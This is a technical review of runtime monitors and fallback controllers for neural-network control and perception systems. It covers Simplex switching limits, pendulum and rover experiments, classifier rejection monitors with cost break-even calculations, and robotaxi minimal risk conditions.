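In the scalar example, V = x² works. From x = 3, V falls from 9 to 6.76 in one step. Near the edge V falls very slowly, so the fallback needs 22 steps to bring the deviation from 4.9 to zero, compared with six from 3. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing fallback designs for guaranteeing eventual recovery without a deadline. Their method requires V to fall by at least a fixed fraction at each step, then searches for the largest region in which the fallback can achieve this. If the fraction is 5%, for example, V would fall to a tenth of its starting value within 45 steps.

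For a pendulum, V has to combine angle and speed, because a lean is less dangerous if the pole is already swinging back. Suppose V = θ² + θω + ω², where θ is the lean angle and ω is the speed at which it grows, both in suitable units, and the fallback can recover every state with V below 1. At an angle of 0.7, a speed of 0.5 gives V = 1.09, which is outside the safe set. A speed of −0.5, back towards upright, gives V = 0.39, which is inside it. A monitor that measured only the angle could not distinguish these two cases. On a graph of angle against speed, the states with V below 1 form an ellipse.

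### Switching before the edge

A monitor checks the state once per control period, and the network's last command stays in force until the next check. Suppose the deviation in the scalar example is 4.5, which is inside the region of attraction, and the network sends the worst possible command, +1. By the next check the deviation has grown to 6.4, and the fallback can no longer recover the system.

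To rule this out, the monitor has to remove the network at a lower limit s, chosen so that one bad command from just below s still ends inside the region:

1.2s + 1 = 5, so s = 3.33

If detecting the problem and changing controllers take longer, more bad commands get through and the limit has to be lower still.

| Extra delay before the fallback acts | Limit on the deviation while the network has control |
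|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| One period | 1.94 |
| Two periods | 0.79 |
| Three periods | No safe limit |

Sha and colleagues proved that a version of Simplex running on three computers removes a misbehaving controller within two sampling periods of a detectable violation. In this example, a two-period delay would leave the network only 16% of the region to work in. A more accurate monitor that takes one period longer may therefore leave the network less room than a crude, fast one.

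These limits assume the worst possible command. A monitor can instead predict the effect of the network's actual command. At a deviation of 4, a command of −0.5 would lead to 4.3, so the monitor accepts it. A command of +0.5 would lead to 5.3, so the monitor rejects it and the fallback sends −1, which leads to 3.8. Prediction lets the network operate almost up to the edge of the safe range, but it requires a good model and enough time to run it in every control period. Phan and colleagues list both methods, along with a third that computes every state the system could reach within one step.

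### Two domains on one chip

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026; preprint September 2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested the design on a real pendulum and a real rover at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. The tests implemented part of a plan from *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, by Biondi, Nesti and colleagues. That plan included several networks that vote and an optional simulator to detect dangerous commands in advance, but the experiments used one network per machine and no simulator.

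Neural networks usually run on a large operating system such as Linux, which has variable response times and many weaknesses that attackers could exploit. If the fallback ran on the same system, one crash or intrusion could disable both. Two separate computers would avoid this but would add size, weight and power consumption, so Nesti and colleagues divided a single chip using a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that assigns each operating system its own processor cores, memory and devices.

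The network runs in the "rich" domain. The "safe" domain contains the monitor and the fallback, and only it can command the motors, so the network's outputs are only proposals. On the pendulum, the monitor also checks that a fresh proposal has arrived, which protects against late outputs much as the expiry times in Microsoft's SOL do. Three of the paper's authors declare holding shares in Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor.

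| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's rule | Switch when an index of the state reaches 1 | Act when an obstacle enters one of three distance zones |
| Fallback | Linear controller with fixed gains | Speed limits of 1.5 and 1 m/s, then a stop |
| Return rule | Index below 0.1 | Automatic after a speed limit, by a person after a stop |
| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Fault or disturbance | A push | Constant high speed, a sudden obstacle, doubled commands |

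### The pendulum experiment

A motor turns a horizontal arm, and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. The controller must turn the arm to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the angle and speed of both the arm and the pole. The network is small, with 769 adjustable parameters, and learned to balance the pole in simulation.

Nobody can write down the exact region of attraction of the real pendulum's fallback controller, so Nesti and colleagues approximated it with the largest ellipsoid they could fit inside it. This ellipsoid is the four-dimensional counterpart of the ellipse above. Their "instability index" is a Lyapunov function that is 0 at balance and 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches control to the fallback.

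Nesti and colleagues then sampled states on the ellipsoid's surface while varying the physical parameters of their model by 5%, and the fallback recovered from every sampled state. The ellipsoid is therefore probably well inside the true region, though they acknowledge that sampling cannot fully guarantee this.

In the experiment a push disturbed the pendulum, and the network's response drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back close to balance, and the network then resumed control. The paper plots one such episode, which is good evidence that the mechanism works on real hardware, but it doesn't report how many pushes the team tried or how often the switch succeeded. The experiment also doesn't show a benefit from the network, since the fallback can balance the pole alone and Nesti and colleagues say the task doesn't strictly require a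 neural network.

Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds. The full trip from the safe domain to the network and back took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds in 10,000 samples. The control period is 4,000 microseconds, so the slowest trip finished only 24 microseconds before the deadline. Ten thousand periods last 40 seconds, and a longer run could well include a late output, so the freshness check is necessary.

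The monitor leaves out the safety margin described in the previous section. It checks the current state, although Nesti and colleagues write that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the state one step ahead. They skipped the prediction because time and computing resources were limited and the ellipsoid was already cautious, and they never saw the pendulum escape as a result. Lack of time seems a weak reason, since a prediction from a simple linear model would need roughly as much arithmetic as the index. The cautious ellipsoid is a better reason, but relying on it means that the pendulum's safety is supported by experiments and not proved.

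### The rover experiment

The rover had to drive a 20-metre route through the laboratory's corridors, with a right turn and a left turn, and stop at a QR code. A laser scanner measured the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. A neural network used these three distances to set the speed and the rate of turn.

Nesti and colleagues drew the rover's safety envelope by hand instead of computing a region of attraction. They write that for complex machines it can be hard to find equations that cover every unsafe situation. The envelope has three zones around the rover. If an obstacle enters the outer zone, the safe domain limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and in the middle zone it limits the speed to 1 m/s. The network continues to steer in both cases. If an obstacle enters the inner zone, the rover stops, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can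 drive again. The team found the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, which made braking hard to calculate.

They tried three kinds of trouble:

- **High speed towards a wall.** The team made the controller send a constant speed close to the rover's maximum of about 3 m/s. The zones slowed the rover in stages, and it stopped without a collision.
- **A sudden obstacle.** Someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond period, in which a rover moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm.
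- **A simulated attack.** An outside user doubled the network's outputs, so it could demand 2 m/s instead of 1. The rover weaved more and entered the outer and middle zones, which limited its speed, but it reached the QR code without a stop.

In normal driving, the two speed limits have no effect because the network can't command more than 1 m/s, so the emergency stop is the only active protection.

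The attack exposes a weakness in the side zones, which the team kept small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They argued that this was safe because the network's output never exceeds 1 m/s. But the design is meant to guard against an untrustworthy network, and the simulated attack removed that limit. Although the rover completed the run, one run is little evidence that the small side zones are adequate at 2 m/s.

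The attack was also mild. The attacker used a control the researchers had built in for the purpose and did not try to break out of the rich domain. The test therefore shows that the zones can restrain a network that drives too fast, but it provides little evidence about whether the hypervisor would withstand a determined intruder.

More than 99% of 10,000 test messages between the domains made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less, and the whole calculation met the 100-millisecond deadline in all 3,000 samples. Building the system was laborious because the researchers had to assign every sensor, port and core to one domain, and they needed several attempts to get the domains to exchange data reliably.

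### When to give control back

Suppose the switch in the scalar example removes the network when the deviation reaches 2 and restores it as soon as the deviation falls below 2. If the network is stuck at +1, it pushes the deviation from 1.9 to 3.28. The fallback needs four steps to bring the deviation down to 1.43, and then the network takes over and pushes it up again. The deviation swings between about 1.4 and 3.4 indefinitely, and the controller changes every few steps.

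Switching rapidly between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. For example, a system might have two deviations, p and q. At each step, controller A sets p to twice the old q and sets q to zero, while controller B sets q to twice the old p and sets p to zero. Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. The table starts from p = 0 and q = 1.

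| Step | A alone (p, q) | A and B in turn (p, q) | Each for two steps (p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 | 0, 0 |

Each controller temporarily enlarges one deviation before removing it, and the other controller takes over at the worst moment. Ponce, Carmona and colleagues note in *Instability in the simplest class of continuous switched linear systems* that such examples were already known. The usual remedy is to switch more slowly. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains that a switch can add energy, which a stable controller needs time to dissipate before the next switch. Hespanha and Morse proved in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that switching among stable linear systems is safe if it is slow enough on average. Vu and Morgansen extended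 this kind of result to systems with delays, where stability also requires an upper limit on the delays.

These theorems don't apply directly to a neural network, because nobody has shown that the network is stable on its own. Simplex instead relies on its rule for switching away from the network. If that rule always acts in time, the state stays within the fallback's region however often the controllers alternate, which is why Phan and colleagues state that the choice of rule for returning to the network does not affect safety. The system may still oscillate without settling, as in the scalar example. A switch that checks only the model's outputs is more dangerous, because it may keep alternating while the state gets steadily worse.

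Nesti and colleagues name three ways to avoid frequent switching: dead zones, hysteresis and blending. A dead zone is a band around the limit in which the switch doesn't react, so sensor noise can't trigger it repeatedly. Hysteresis means using separate limits for leaving the network's control and returning to it. The pendulum leaves at an index of 1 and returns below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, the state has to come within about a third of the distance from balance to the edge before the network regains control.

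Blending mixes the two controllers' commands in changing proportions. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes this to avoid the sudden transitions of ordinary Simplex, the problem that bumpless transfer solves for a PID controller. But a proof that the fallback works alone doesn't cover a blend, because a blend passes on part of a wrong command. At a deviation of 4 in the scalar example, the fallback would send −1 and reduce the deviation to 3.8. If the network sends +1 and the switch weights the two commands equally, they cancel out and the deviation grows to 4.8. Another such step takes it to 5.76, which is beyond recovery.

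Hysteresis doesn't test whether the network has improved before returning control to it. If the scalar example's network were still stuck at +1, a return limit of 0.5 would give the system a calmer interval before the network drove it out again. The 2025 paper *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* uses a similar rule, returning control once the system is "safe and stable".

One of Phan and colleagues' return rules tests the network by simulating what it would do over the next several steps. The switch waits to return control if the monitor would have to intervene again. Their rover uses a simpler rule and returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. That distance covers the 0.41 m needed for stopping plus five time steps at top speed.

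### Retraining the network behind the switch

A network can be trained further while the fallback is in control. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs of the rover. While the fallback was driving, the software recorded what the network would have done, penalised the dangerous proposals and retrained the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the switch from 1,000 starting points. After retraining, runs with a dangerous command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

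A switch can also prevent training from correcting a network's faults. In a separate pendulum simulation, Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each dangerous command with the fallback's command and learning only from the replacement. When they tested these networks without the fallback, all 1,000 runs ended in a dangerous command, after about 15 steps on average. Networks penalized for their own dangerous commands produced none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Engineers who collect training data from a system with a safety switch should therefore record the rejected outputs as well as the substitutes.

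The third test, a simulated artificial pancreas, used a fixed safe value as its fallback. The controller can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the most cautious command is to turn the pump off. The network was deliberately undertrained at first, and the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs. After retraining, it took over in none of the other 9,600. The monitor guarded only against low blood sugar, but blood sugar rises if the pump stays off for long, so zero insulin is safe only for a limited time.

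### What the guarantee depends on

The region of attraction comes from a model of the system, and wear or damage can make the model wrong. If the actuator's maximum output in the scalar example falls from 1 to 0.8, the region's edge moves from 5 to 4. The safe limit for a network that may send the worst command falls from 3.33 to 2.67, so a monitor with the old limit would switch too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha developed *RSimplex* because the original design may stop working after a physical failure changes how the system behaves. The proof also doesn't cover a push strong enough to carry the system out of the region before any controller can act.

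The monitor also needs the plant's true state as input. Sha and colleagues assume that this state is observable, and Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to all of it. When sensors measure only part of the state, software can usually reconstruct the rest from past measurements and commands, but Phan and colleagues warn that this is error-prone. A small, known measurement error is manageable. If the sensor in the scalar example may be wrong by up to 0.3, the monitor can switch 0.3 earlier.

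The pendulum comes close to meeting this requirement, because encoders measure both angles directly. For the rover, Nesti and colleagues defined the safe domain using the laser scanner rather than the camera, partly because the scanner's signals can be converted into distances without machine learning. But the network uses the same three distances, so if the scanner missed an obstacle, such as a glass door, the network, the monitor and the fallback would all fail to detect it. The researchers' rover had no check for sensor faults, but they recommend adding one.

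If a learned model supplies the state, the guarantee no longer follows. Suppose the true deviation is 6 and a vision model estimates it as 2. The estimate is well inside the region, so the monitor leaves the network in control, although even the fallback could no longer recover the system. The proof about the fallback is still correct, but it applies to a state that the system isn't in. No fixed margin solves this, because nobody can say in advance how large the vision model's error may be. The engineers then have to judge whether the vision model's estimate is correct. Simplex avoids having to make this kind of judgment about control commands by monitoring the state instead.

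## Classifiers that withhold doubtful outputs: how many errors monitors catch

When the system's state comes from a learned model, such as a camera model that detects whether the road ahead is clear, a monitor has to check whether that model's output is reliable. Much of the research on such monitors concerns classifiers, which assign each input to a category such as "pedestrian" or "30 km/h sign".

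### Easy errors and hard ones

A monitor can detect some failures without knowing the right answer. A clock or a simple rule is enough to catch an output that is missing, late, out of range or physically impossible, like a car that jumps 50 metres between two camera images. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a watchdog timer that also rejects outputs that arrive too early, because an unusually short calculation can be a sign of trouble. The timer works with any classifier and takes almost no computing power, but engineers have to retune it when the hardware changes, and it lets most wrong answers through.

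Wrong but plausible outputs are hard to detect, such as when a sign reader outputs "80" for a 30 km/h sign. Detecting such an error requires other evidence that the model is unreliable on that input.

### Four kinds of evidence

The cheapest evidence is the classifier's own confidence. A neural network gives each category a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

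pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

where zᵢ is the score of category i. If the sign reader's scores for 30, 50 and 80 km/h are 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 accepts "30". This check catches errors on borderline inputs, where two categories have similar scores, but it misses confident errors. Doubling all three scores raises the top number above 0.99, although the sign has become no clearer. Zoppi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many networks are almost always highly confident on inputs far from their training data, which is where a warning would be most useful.

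A second approach directly measures how far an input is from the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys several ways to do this. Simple image statistics can reveal a faulty camera or unusual lighting, but not a new kind of object. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, can do better because it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Other monitors compare the values inside the classifier with those it produced on training data. All of these methods can miss errors on inputs that look familiar. They also reject unfamiliar inputs that the classifier would have handled correctly.

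Disagreement between models is a third sign. Engineers can run several different classifiers, or run one network several times with random parts switched off. If the answers differ, the monitor rejects the output. This method misses any error that the models share, the same weakness that limits majority voting. It also multiplies the computing time, which makes it too slow for many real-time systems.

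The last kind of evidence is consistency, either over time or with other sensors. An object shouldn't appear and disappear in successive video frames, so a monitor can reject a detection that flickers, but it will miss a mistake that persists across frames. A laser scanner can check whether a camera model has put an object in the right place, but it can't detect the number on a speed-limit sign. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that other sensors are powerful checks on geometry but of little use when the only question is what an object is.

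Good results in the paper that introduces a detector are weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. In an earlier benchmark, Ferreira and others got unsatisfactory results from several methods that had done well in the papers that introduced them.

### When a monitor is worth having

A monitor that sounds accurate can still reject far more correct outputs than wrong ones. Take a model that gets 1 output in 1,000 wrong and a monitor that catches 90% of the errors and rejects 1% of the correct outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the results are:

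| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 98,901 | 999 | 99,900 |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All outputs | 98,911 | 1,089 | 100,000 |

Only about 8% of the rejections are real errors. Whether the switch pays depends on two costs. Let M be the cost of a wrong output that reaches the equipment and S the cost of using a substitute once. Without the switch, the 100 errors cost 100M. With it, the cost is 10M for the missed errors plus 1,089S for the substitutes. The switch therefore pays if

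90M > 1,089S, or M > 12.1S

The monitor is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 12 times as much harm as a substitution. This threshold is the number of rejections per caught error (12.1), so readers can calculate it for any published monitor.

This break-even figure depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If the model makes ten times as many errors and the monitor is unchanged, the figure falls to 2.1. If the model improves to 1 error in 10,000, it rises to 112, because the monitor rejects about as many correct outputs as before and has fewer errors to catch. A better model therefore needs a better monitor, at least if substitutions do substantial harm.

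Fewer false alarms help more here than a higher catch rate. Catching every error instead of 90% would lower the figure only from 12.1 to 11, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to 2.1.

A system can pass the test and still be unusable. A model that produces ten outputs a second would trigger a false alarm about every ten seconds. That would hardly matter if the substitute left a radiator slightly cool, but passengers would not accept a car that made an emergency stop that often, however large M is. The calculation also treats S as fixed, although a substitute that is harmless in one situation can be dangerous in another.

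### Fail-controlled classifiers

Zoppi and colleagues use the term "fail-controlled classifier" for a classifier combined with a monitor that can withhold the classifier's answers. The combination can be right, be wrong or give no output. It can never be right more often than the original classifier, because the monitor doesn't correct anything. The aim is to replace wrong answers with missing ones, which are easier for the rest of the system to handle.

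The researchers tested this on six data sets. Three contained tables of measurements, and the task was to distinguish normal operation from network attacks, software errors or faults in a control system. The other three contained pictures of flowers, fruit, and ten mixed categories of object. To simulate surprises, the researchers included some attacks, errors and faults only in the test data. They also rotated, recoloured or added noise to 30% of the test images.

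Each classifier ran with eight monitors, one at a time. Two checked confidence, one with a fixed threshold of 0.8 and the other with a threshold tuned to reject roughly 15% of the classifier's outputs. Two were input checkers, small models that classified inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. The other four each combined a confidence check with an input checker and rejected an output if either check failed.

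The table shows results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. "Confidence" means the tuned threshold, and the input checker is a single decision tree. The error and rejection figures are percentages of all outputs, and the last column gives the break-even figure.

| Data | Monitor | Errors before | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Rejections per caught error |
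|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | Confidence | 12.3 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| | Input checker | 12.3 | 2.4 | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| | Both | 12.3 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| Control-system faults | Confidence | 12.6 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| | Input checker | 12.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| | Both | 12.6 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Software errors | Confidence | 6.3 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| | Input checker | 6.3 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
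| | Both | 6.3 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 3.5 |

No monitor was best on every dataset. On the control-system data, the input checker was nearly perfect and the confidence check was nearly useless, probably because the classifier's training data contained no oil leaks. Unfamiliar data made up 12% of the test set, close to the classifier's 12.6% error rate, so the classifier probably labelled almost every oil leak as normal with high confidence. But the leaks were easy to recognise as unfamiliar.

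That result may be hard to repeat in a plant. Decision trees learn from labelled examples, so this kind of checker needs examples of unfamiliar data as well as familiar data. It will do well if the unfamiliar examples resemble the fault that later occurs, but nobody can ensure this for a new kind of fault.

Combining the two checks caught the most errors, but on the network data, adding the confidence check to the input checker led to about ten more rejections for each additional error caught. The figure for the software errors was similar. The average in the last column does not show this, so a designer adding a second monitor should calculate the break-even figure for the addition alone.

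The fixed threshold of 0.8 did badly. On the network data, it caught 0.2% of the random forest's errors. For logistic regression, a simpler classifier, it caught 93% of the errors but withheld 62% of all outputs. The same threshold evidently has different effects on different models, so engineers can't reuse one model's confidence threshold for another.

The image results were less encouraging. AlexNet, an older neural network, got 41% of one set of images wrong. The most cautious monitor reduced wrong answers to 14% of all images, but it also reduced correct answers from 59% to 34%. Of the answers it let through, 29% were wrong. The tuned confidence check had about the same share of wrong answers among those it accepted, but it let through far more correct ones.

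All these classifiers made many more errors than a good controller would, so the break-even figures in the table can't be carried over to a reliable model. A reasonable place to start is with the monitor's two rates, the share of errors it catches and the share of correct outputs it rejects. The input checker on the network data caught 81% of errors and rejected 15% of correct outputs. If those rates stayed the same and only 1 output in 1,000 was wrong, the break-even figure would rise from 2.3 to about 187. The real figure would probably be lower, since many of the false alarms must have come from the unfamiliar records the researchers had added. For the control-system faults, the same calculation gives only 1.9.

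### More measures and more data sets

A single uncertainty measure misses certain errors, so the same research group built a monitor that uses several. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) introduced this monitor, SPROUT, which calculates the measures for each output and combines them into one decision to accept or reject it. SPROUT doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so it can be used with a bought-in model.

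In a later and much larger benchmark, *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) tested SPROUT on 35 data sets of tables and images with more than 20 classifiers. They report that it consistently rejected a significant portion of the errors, and in some cases all of them. The range of data sets makes it less likely that SPROUT works only on favourable examples. But a monitor can catch every error by rejecting every output, so catching all the errors means little unless we also know how many correct outputs were rejected.

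### Three monitors on a runway detector

A test from April 2026 is closer to a control system. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues monitored a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during an aircraft's landing approach. A landing system could use the runway's position in the image to work out where the aircraft is.

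The network draws a box around the runway in an image. It was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. The network got about 20% of the images wrong.

Three monitors worked in sequence:

1. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned approach, for example a roll of no more than 10 degrees. It used navigation data and didn't look at the image.
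2. The second measured the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images.
3. The third looked at numbers in the network's last layer. Dario and colleagues had recorded these numbers for correct detections, grouped similar ones and put a box around each group, meaning a lowest and highest value for each number. The monitor rejected a detection that fell outside every box.

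The table gives percentages of all images, apart from the last column.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Rejections per caught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.5 |
| Image appearance | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Network's last layer | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 4.2 |

The three monitors caught mostly different errors, and Dario and colleagues stress that they complement each other. Together they caught nearly half the errors, but much of the apparent safety gain came from rejecting a lot of images. They rejected 4.2 images per caught error, only slightly better than the roughly five expected from rejecting images at random, since the classifier gets one image in five wrong. In total they rejected 41% of the images, and the error rate among the rest fell only from 20% to 18%.

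This is a slightly unfair way to judge the first monitor, which is meant to keep the network within the conditions it was designed for, whether or not it would have worked outside them. The 70% rule is also strict, so some "errors" may be harmless boxes that were only slightly off. Even so, only the last-layer monitor was clearly better than chance at finding errors in ordinary images.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the images with fog, blur, noise or excessive brightness. With the lightest noise, the network was wrong on 32% of the images. The appearance monitor caught essentially every error, but it rejected 99.8% of all the images, including nearly all of the 68% that the network got right. Rejecting this many may be acceptable if such noise is rare and the aircraft has another way to land.

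Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the last-layer monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. The noise that causes the network's errors also changes the internal numbers on which this monitor depends. The appearance monitor missed about five errors in six with one moderate kind of blur, presumably because the blurred images still had ordinary brightness and detail.

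Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for a safety-critical system. The test judged each image separately, so it doesn't show how losing 41% of its runway positions during an approach would have affected an aircraft. The aircraft might estimate its position from its previous course if the losses were scattered, but it couldn't do so for long if they were clustered in the last few seconds.

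### Measuring the effect on the whole system

A single catch rate gives all errors equal weight, but many errors have little effect on the system. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a vision model that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which may not change what the car does. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, depending on the car's speed and its distance from the person.

Some researchers run the same simulated journey with and without the monitor, and count the crashes it prevents and the interventions that weren't needed. Ferreira and colleagues describe one such test, in which monitors kept a taxiing aircraft on the runway every time the neural network controlling it would have steered it off. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a driving monitor separately on safety and on completing the mission, so that not every perception error counts as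 equally hazardous.

Tests of this kind are better evidence for a switch than a catch rate, because they include the substitute. Their results are harder to generalise, because they depend on the simulator and the chosen journeys. But testing the vision model alone is not a safe alternative. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

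### When errors come in runs

The break-even calculation counted each output separately, but a model's errors tend to come in runs. A run can be easier to catch than a single error because the monitor has several chances to detect it. The monitor can also wait for two rejections in a row before using the substitute, which filters out isolated false alarms.

The table applies this waiting rule to the earlier example, with 100 errors in 100,000 outputs. In the second and third rows below the original, the errors come in ten runs of ten. "Independent" means that the monitor's decision on one output doesn't affect its chance of being right about the next. In the last row, the monitor makes the same decision throughout a run, and its false alarms also come in runs of ten.

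| Rule and pattern | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Rejections per caught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every rejection | 90 | 10 | 999 | 12.1 |
| Wait for two, isolated errors | 1 | 99 | 11 | 13 |
| Wait for two, errors in runs, independent decisions | 73 | 27 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Wait for two, everything in runs | 81 | 19 | 899 | 12.1 |

When errors come in runs and the monitor's decisions are independent, waiting almost eliminates false alarms. Apart from rare coincidences, the first wrong output in each run still gets through, and so do some later ones. Compared with acting on every rejection, waiting saves about 1,006 substitutions and lets through 17 more errors, so it is better unless a missed error does more harm than about 59 substitutions. A car that waits for a second image before braking makes the same trade-off.

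If the false alarms also come in runs, waiting loses its advantage and only delays the response. This is probably more realistic for a camera, because a monitor that rejects an odd but harmless image will usually reject the next one as well.

The average number of missed errors also doesn't show how they are distributed. If the monitor's decisions are independent, the chance of missing all ten errors in a run is one in ten billion, even without the waiting rule. If it makes the same decision throughout the run, the chance is one in ten. Both cases average 10 missed errors in 100,000 outputs, but in the second the missed errors tend to come together. One wrong frame may do no harm to a car, while ten in a row may cause a crash, so the harm per missed error isn't constant. A designer needs to know how often the monitor misses a whole run, which tests on unrelated images can't measure.

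### What happens after a rejection

Ferreira and colleagues found that in most studies the monitor only raises a flag, and that researchers rarely investigate what the system should do next. A high catch rate therefore supports the assumption that the monitor catches errors, but it doesn't test how well the system responds to them.

When a classifier withholds an output, the usual fallback is to hand control to a simpler controller, a human driver or the brakes. In a vision-based system, a simple controller that needs no learned vision may not exist, a person may react too slowly, and stopping can itself be dangerous. Missing outputs are easier to handle in a fail-safe system. Zoppi and colleagues point out that a railway system can treat several missing messages as a failure and move to a safe state.

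The system can sometimes recover a usable answer instead of withholding the output. If fog has spoiled an image, software can reduce the haze and run the classifier again. A backup sensor can replace a broken one. If a classifier can't decide between "car" and "truck", Ferreira and colleagues suggest it might output "vehicle", which is less informative but may be all the controller needs.

The right response to a rejected output depends on why the monitor rejected it. Removing noise from an image won't help if the animal in it isn't among the classifier's categories, because the classifier has no correct label to give. A monitor that reports only "reject" doesn't give the switch the reason.

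Zoppi and colleagues propose passing a rejected input to a second classifier, then a third, until one gives an answer that its own monitor accepts. If each classifier withholds 10% of its answers, two would leave 1% of inputs unanswered, provided that, as with voting, different inputs are difficult for each. The second classifier's monitor may also accept a wrong answer on an input that the first was right to reject.

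### Correcting the model instead of shutting it down

All these monitors act only when an output is bad enough to reject. Saito and colleagues propose a design that acts sooner. It detects early signs in the model's outputs that its inputs are moving away from the training data, then corrects or retrains the model as needed so that the plant can keep running. They call this goal "fail-soft" operation, in contrast to the conventional design, which shuts down when it detects an anomaly.

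A Japanese conference talk by Saito, Yamamoto and Nonomura, *機械学習モデルを活用したFF制御における構造的安全設計* ("Structural safety design in feedforward control using machine-learning models"), seems to cover the same work. Feedforward control acts on an expected disturbance before it affects the plant. For example, a model in a heating system might predict how much the afternoon sun will warm the rooms, and the controller would turn down the radiators in advance.

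The idea suits this kind of control because thermometer readings show within hours whether a prediction was right. If a new building next door blocks the sun, the model will predict temperatures that are too high every afternoon. When the predictions have been 2 °C too high for several days, the system can subtract 2 °C immediately and retrain the model once it has enough new data. A pedestrian detector gets no such feedback, and Ferreira and colleagues note that people often have to label recordings afterwards to find out whether a vision model was right.

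The published abstract reports no test results, and the approach has clear risks. The model's outputs may change because the weather has changed, in which case there is nothing to correct. If the thermometer is drifting, retraining will build its error into the model, and the monitor may then detect nothing unusual. A simple correction also works only for a steady bias, not for predictions that are too high one day and too low the next.

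Retraining doesn't remove the need for a substitute either. Something has to control the plant while the new model trains, and the new model may be worse than the old one. Engineers would have to test it before giving it control, for example by logging its commands in shadow mode or simulating its next few steps, as one of Phan and colleagues' return rules does.

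## Robotaxis: when stopping is not a safe substitute

When a driverless taxi's software can no longer be relied on to drive, the usual substitute is to stop or pull over. This fixed value isn't always safe. Although a stationary car can't run into anything, braking takes time and space, and the car may end up somewhere dangerous or in other people's way. In the incidents below, one car braked too late, another stopped and then moved off again, and part of a fleet stopped all over a city at once.

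### What "minimal risk condition" means

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, calls the intended end point of a fallback a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a human driver or an automated system reaches when a trip cannot continue. It is meant to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk need not be the lowest possible, despite the name. A UN draft from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, uses the weaker term "mitigated risk condition".

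The definition leaves open where the car may stop. A wide shoulder clearly qualifies, but a lane full of moving traffic is debatable. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes separating the stop a car can manage from the stop people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a perfect driving system could only stop in the lane, so the two are the same. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may only be able to stop in the lane, but the expected stop is on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed even if it could not have reached it.

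Without that distinction, the term becomes circular. If a minimal risk condition is whatever stop the car can achieve in its current state, every car that stops meets the requirement.

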